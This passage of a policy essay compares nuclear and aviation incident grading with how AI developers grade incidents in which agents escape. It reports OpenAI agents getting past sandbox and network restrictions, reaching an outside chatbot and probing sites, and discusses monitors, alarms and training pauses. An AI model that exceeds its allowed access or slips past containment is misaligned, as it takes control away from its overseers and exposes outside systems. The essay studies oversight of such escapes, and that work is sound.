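Such strict matching leaves only a few events in each list, and the systems will have changed several times before a list is long enough to show a trend. Bands can help a developer decide which of this month's events to investigate first. To find out whether its barriers are improving or weakening, the developer would do better to repeat the same staged attacks on every new model, as AISI did with its sandboxes, and publish the failure rates side by side.

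## Who assigns the grade and what it should set in motion

When inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) find that a plant made a mistake, they rate the mistake green, white, yellow or red, and the agency uses the colour to help decide how closely to watch the plant afterwards. AI developers mostly choose their own response. When a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm on 27 June 2026, the staff on call were free to let the test continue, and they did.

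### What follows from a colour

Each colour stands for a band of ΔCDP, the extra chance of core damage that the mistake caused.

| Colour | ΔCDP | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | below 10⁻⁶ | very low |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | low to moderate |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | substantial |
| Red | 10⁻⁴ or more | high |

The NRC also places every reactor in one of five performance categories. NEI Magazine reports that 90 of the 95 American reactors were in the best category for 2025. Those 90 receive only the baseline programme, which still means thousands of hours of inspection each. The other five had one or two problems of low significance, so they get extra inspections and the NRC follows up on their repairs. Oversight increases again in the third and fourth categories, and a reactor in the fifth has to shut down. Operators therefore know in advance how the NRC will respond to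 a poor record.

Inspectors assign each colour to a single mistake. If two pieces of safety equipment are out of order at the same time for unrelated reasons, inspectors usually rate each fault separately and leave out the danger of the overlap. The precursor analysts include that danger, so in such cases they cannot adopt the inspectors' colour as their own result.

The NRC uses precursor scores mainly to learn, by correcting its plant models and looking for trends such as a rise in generator failures. It also includes events that score 10⁻³ or more in two annual reports to Congress, one on abnormal occurrences and one on the agency's own performance. Preventing highly significant precursors is one of the NRC's performance goals, so a high score reflects badly on the regulator as well as on the plant.

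### Keeping the analysts apart from licensing

That gives the agency some reason to prefer low scores, and the staff who license plants have another reason. After the Davis-Besse decision in 2001, an analyst in the licensing office would have been scoring a risk that colleagues had just accepted.

When the NRC's commissioners moved the precursor programme to the agency's research office in 1998, they wrote that the analysis of events must keep "a degree of independence" and, in particular, stay independent of licensing. The research office produces the preliminary score, and the licensing office sees it before the plant does.

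The second analyst and the plant's 30-day review, described earlier, are further checks. The NRC also publishes its detailed analyses of events that fell just short of the precursor threshold, so outsiders can dispute a low score as well as a high one.

The graders are independent of licensing, but they all work for the same agency, and the separation has other limits. The head of the branch sometimes acts as the second analyst, so one fewer person reads the analysis. Since 2006, the precursor staff have also been able to adopt inspectors' ratings, and most of the 2024 precursors carried a rating from the inspection programme.

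### A risk estimate that did not prevent a crash

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for such a failure to their flight manuals. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

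In December, FAA engineers estimated that if nobody fixed the software, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or roughly one every two or three years. A U.S. House committee made the estimate public a year later.

On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed all 157 people aboard. The pilots had cut power to the motor pushing the nose down, as the instructions required, but could not regain control. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

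The estimate was alarming, but it covered decades and thousands of aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying, and Boeing expected to finish the repair within months, so the same rate implied a small fraction of one crash before then. As with a degraded condition at a reactor, a short exposure makes almost any fault look tolerable, but that reasoning is valid only if the estimated rate is about right.

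The crash estimate depended heavily on how often pilots would handle the failure correctly. According to the House committee, the engineers assumed that 99 crews in 100 would. If every crash in the calculation required a crew to mishandle the failure, assuming that one crew in ten would do so, instead of one in 100, would have raised the estimate tenfold, to about 150 crashes.

The FAA's method is called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Its users trace a chain of events from a fault to an unsafe outcome and estimate the probability of each outcome once the fault has occurred. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) identifies weaknesses that bear directly on the MAX estimate:

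- TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably pilots, cabin crew and maintenance staff would do what the analysis relied on.
- When data on those probabilities were missing, FAA staff mostly filled the gap with engineering judgement, although the handbook also allowed them to use the fault trees from an aircraft's certification.
- Analysts did not model how failures depend on one another, which can make a risk look smaller than it is and "lead to an unsafe decision".

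The reviewers recommended that the FAA consider the common-cause calculations used in nuclear power. They also described how nuclear analysts estimate human error by taking a basic error rate for each task, often measured in simulators, and adjusting it for training, fatigue and stress.

Under the FAA's safety manual, a condition counts as unsafe, whatever its calculated risk, if a foreseeable single failure or common cause could end in catastrophe. But that label does not determine how long aircraft may keep flying with the condition. For the MAX, the interim protection was instructions to pilots, and TARAM could not measure how well pilots would follow them. An AI developer that responds to an escape by telling staff to watch the agents more closely is also relying on people whose failure rate nobody has tested.

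### Who grades AI events

As of December 2026, developers grade most AI events themselves, and outsiders have looked at only a few. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, at the company's invitation, whereas the NRC's reviews take months.

The pool of outside investigators is also small. Johnson reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents. The critics ask why the companies do not hire established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to preserve evidence and trace an intruder, but they have less experience of working out why an AI agent acted as it did, so a good investigation probably needs both kinds of organisation.

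In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to score the severity of events and to work with independent auditors. The agencies give two examples of factors that might determine severity: the uninstructed actions an agent took, and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. The second measures outcome, and neither measures the barriers that remained. A developer that used only these two would give a low score to the replaced file at OpenAI, where nothing but luck is known to have stopped the agents' code from running. Because the two factors are only examples, a developer can add the remaining barriers as a third.

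The guidance also says that after an event, developers should collect, retain and analyse evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, and verify and strengthen containment before agents start work again. They should write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, use software to enforce it automatically, and rehearse those responses in drills. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to know the risks when they decide.

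All of this is voluntary. The agencies say that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, but they have not yet published a severity scale. Until they do, a developer can rate its own incident as minor and conclude that some of the practices do not apply to it.

NIST lists further unfinished work in its November bulletin, including guidance on monitoring, evidence collection and how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. The bulletin summarises a workshop of more than 400 people held in May, before the summer's escapes.

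### Deadlines for outside auditors

On 3 December the White House's AI task force and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set the first deadlines for the voluntary accord they had signed in September. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due in January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also gives a January date for board reviews.

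Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing a date. The companies will also choose their own auditors, but a nuclear plant cannot choose who scores its events.

To grade incidents as well as monitor models, an auditor would need a contract that grants access to the original logs, the right to grade events the company has not reported, and permission to publish a grade the company disputes. If the auditor could grade only reported events, the company would still decide which events the auditor considers.

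### OpenAI's pause and its conditions for resuming

On 20 September an OpenAI agent assigned to find information got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside. OpenAI said that its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a human reviewer received it within another three minutes. On 25 September the company announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its newest models. Its public products kept running.

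KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The first came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

OpenAI rated the September event as less severe than the earlier ones but still halted training. The argument for halting is that agents kept escaping even after repairs, and a series of mild escapes can reveal a weak barrier as clearly as one severe escape. Aviation's Event Risk Classification deliberately excludes repetition from an event's grade, so a developer that uses it needs a separate rule for repeated events.

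The margin was also thinner than the rating suggests. Training and isolation had failed, and according to OpenAI the only protection left was the alarm and the people who answered it. Under the scheme used here for the other incidents, that margin is minimal, even though the alarm was far quicker than OpenAI's response in July.

OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers of protection. It also abandoned the training run, although that run already penalised such escapes, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

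An outsider cannot check whether a company is confident, and OpenAI's failed restart in July shows that confidence can be misplaced. A testable condition would set a number, for example by requiring each of the two new layers to stop all of 30 different staged escapes. That would put the upper bound on each layer's failure rate at about 10 per cent. If the layers shared no weakness, the upper bound for both failing together would be about 1 per cent.

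The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI said in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, a barrier that outsiders could verify more easily than the quality of a monitor.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before training resumed, proposes requiring structured safety documents to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI describes that as an aspiration, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes such arguments harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is where it belongs after an escape. It would work better if someone outside the company had to accept the argument.

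### Matching the response to the grade

The table lists a suggested response for each margin when an event's end state is a catastrophe. The idea of fixed consequences comes from the NRC and the restart checks come from the October guidance, but nobody has tried the combination.

| Margin, counting only the developer's barriers | Response |
|---|---|
| Effective | Record the marking of each barrier and look for similar events. |
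| Limited | A second grader checks the markings, and the developer repairs the barriers that failed. |
| Minimal | Stop the kind of run that produced the event until the repaired barriers pass new tests. |
| Not effective | Do the same, give an outside grader the logs, and leave the restart to executives. |

The margin should count only the developer's barriers because the developer can repair only those. A margin that counts every barrier instead indicates how urgently to warn the outsiders whose defences held. An event could move up one row, towards the lighter response, if its end state is milder, and down one row if it is the third similar event within a few months.

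Under this table, the alarm of 27 June would have stopped the test because the margin that day was minimal. The drawback is that work would also stop after some harmless events. Developers would then have a reason to improve their barriers, but also to dispute grades.

### How grading goes wrong

Developers who grade their own events can make honest mistakes, because they know what they meant a barrier to do and may mark it as working on that basis. They also write the account that others read, and its wording can affect how careful people are afterwards. A second grader could work from the logs and record each marking before seeing the developer's. Comparing the two sets of markings would show how much the grade depends on who assigned it.

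Challenges to scores can bias the record even if every correction is right. Suppose that 20 events lie near a threshold and ten belong above it. The first grading gets four wrong in each direction, so it still places ten above the line. The companies challenge those ten and get the four errors overturned. Only six events are now above the threshold, because nobody had a reason to challenge the four that were wrongly placed below it. The NRC's practice of having a second analyst check low scores as well guards against this, and an AI auditor could copy it by rechecking a random sample of the events a developer graded as minor.

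Once a grade can stop a training run, staff may also hesitate to report. Protections like those for pilots would help, but a fall in reports could still mean either that safety has improved or that people have stopped filing. A developer therefore needs a count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as the number of automatic alarms. If monitors raise 200 alarms in each of two quarters but the number that become incident reports falls from 40 to 10, an auditor should read the alarms that did not lead to reports.

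A good grade can weaken oversight when people take it as proof of safety. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that the NRC considered the owner of Davis-Besse a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. The five performance categories carry a similar risk, since a plant with a clean record gets the fewest inspections. The NRC limits this risk by never reducing inspection below the baseline. An AI auditor should likewise keep testing barriers at a developer whose recent events all received good grades.

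A mild set of incidents should not clear a model for release either, because incidents test only the barriers that agents happened to reach. OpenAI made its decisions on training and release separately in September. While training was paused, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already finished. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.
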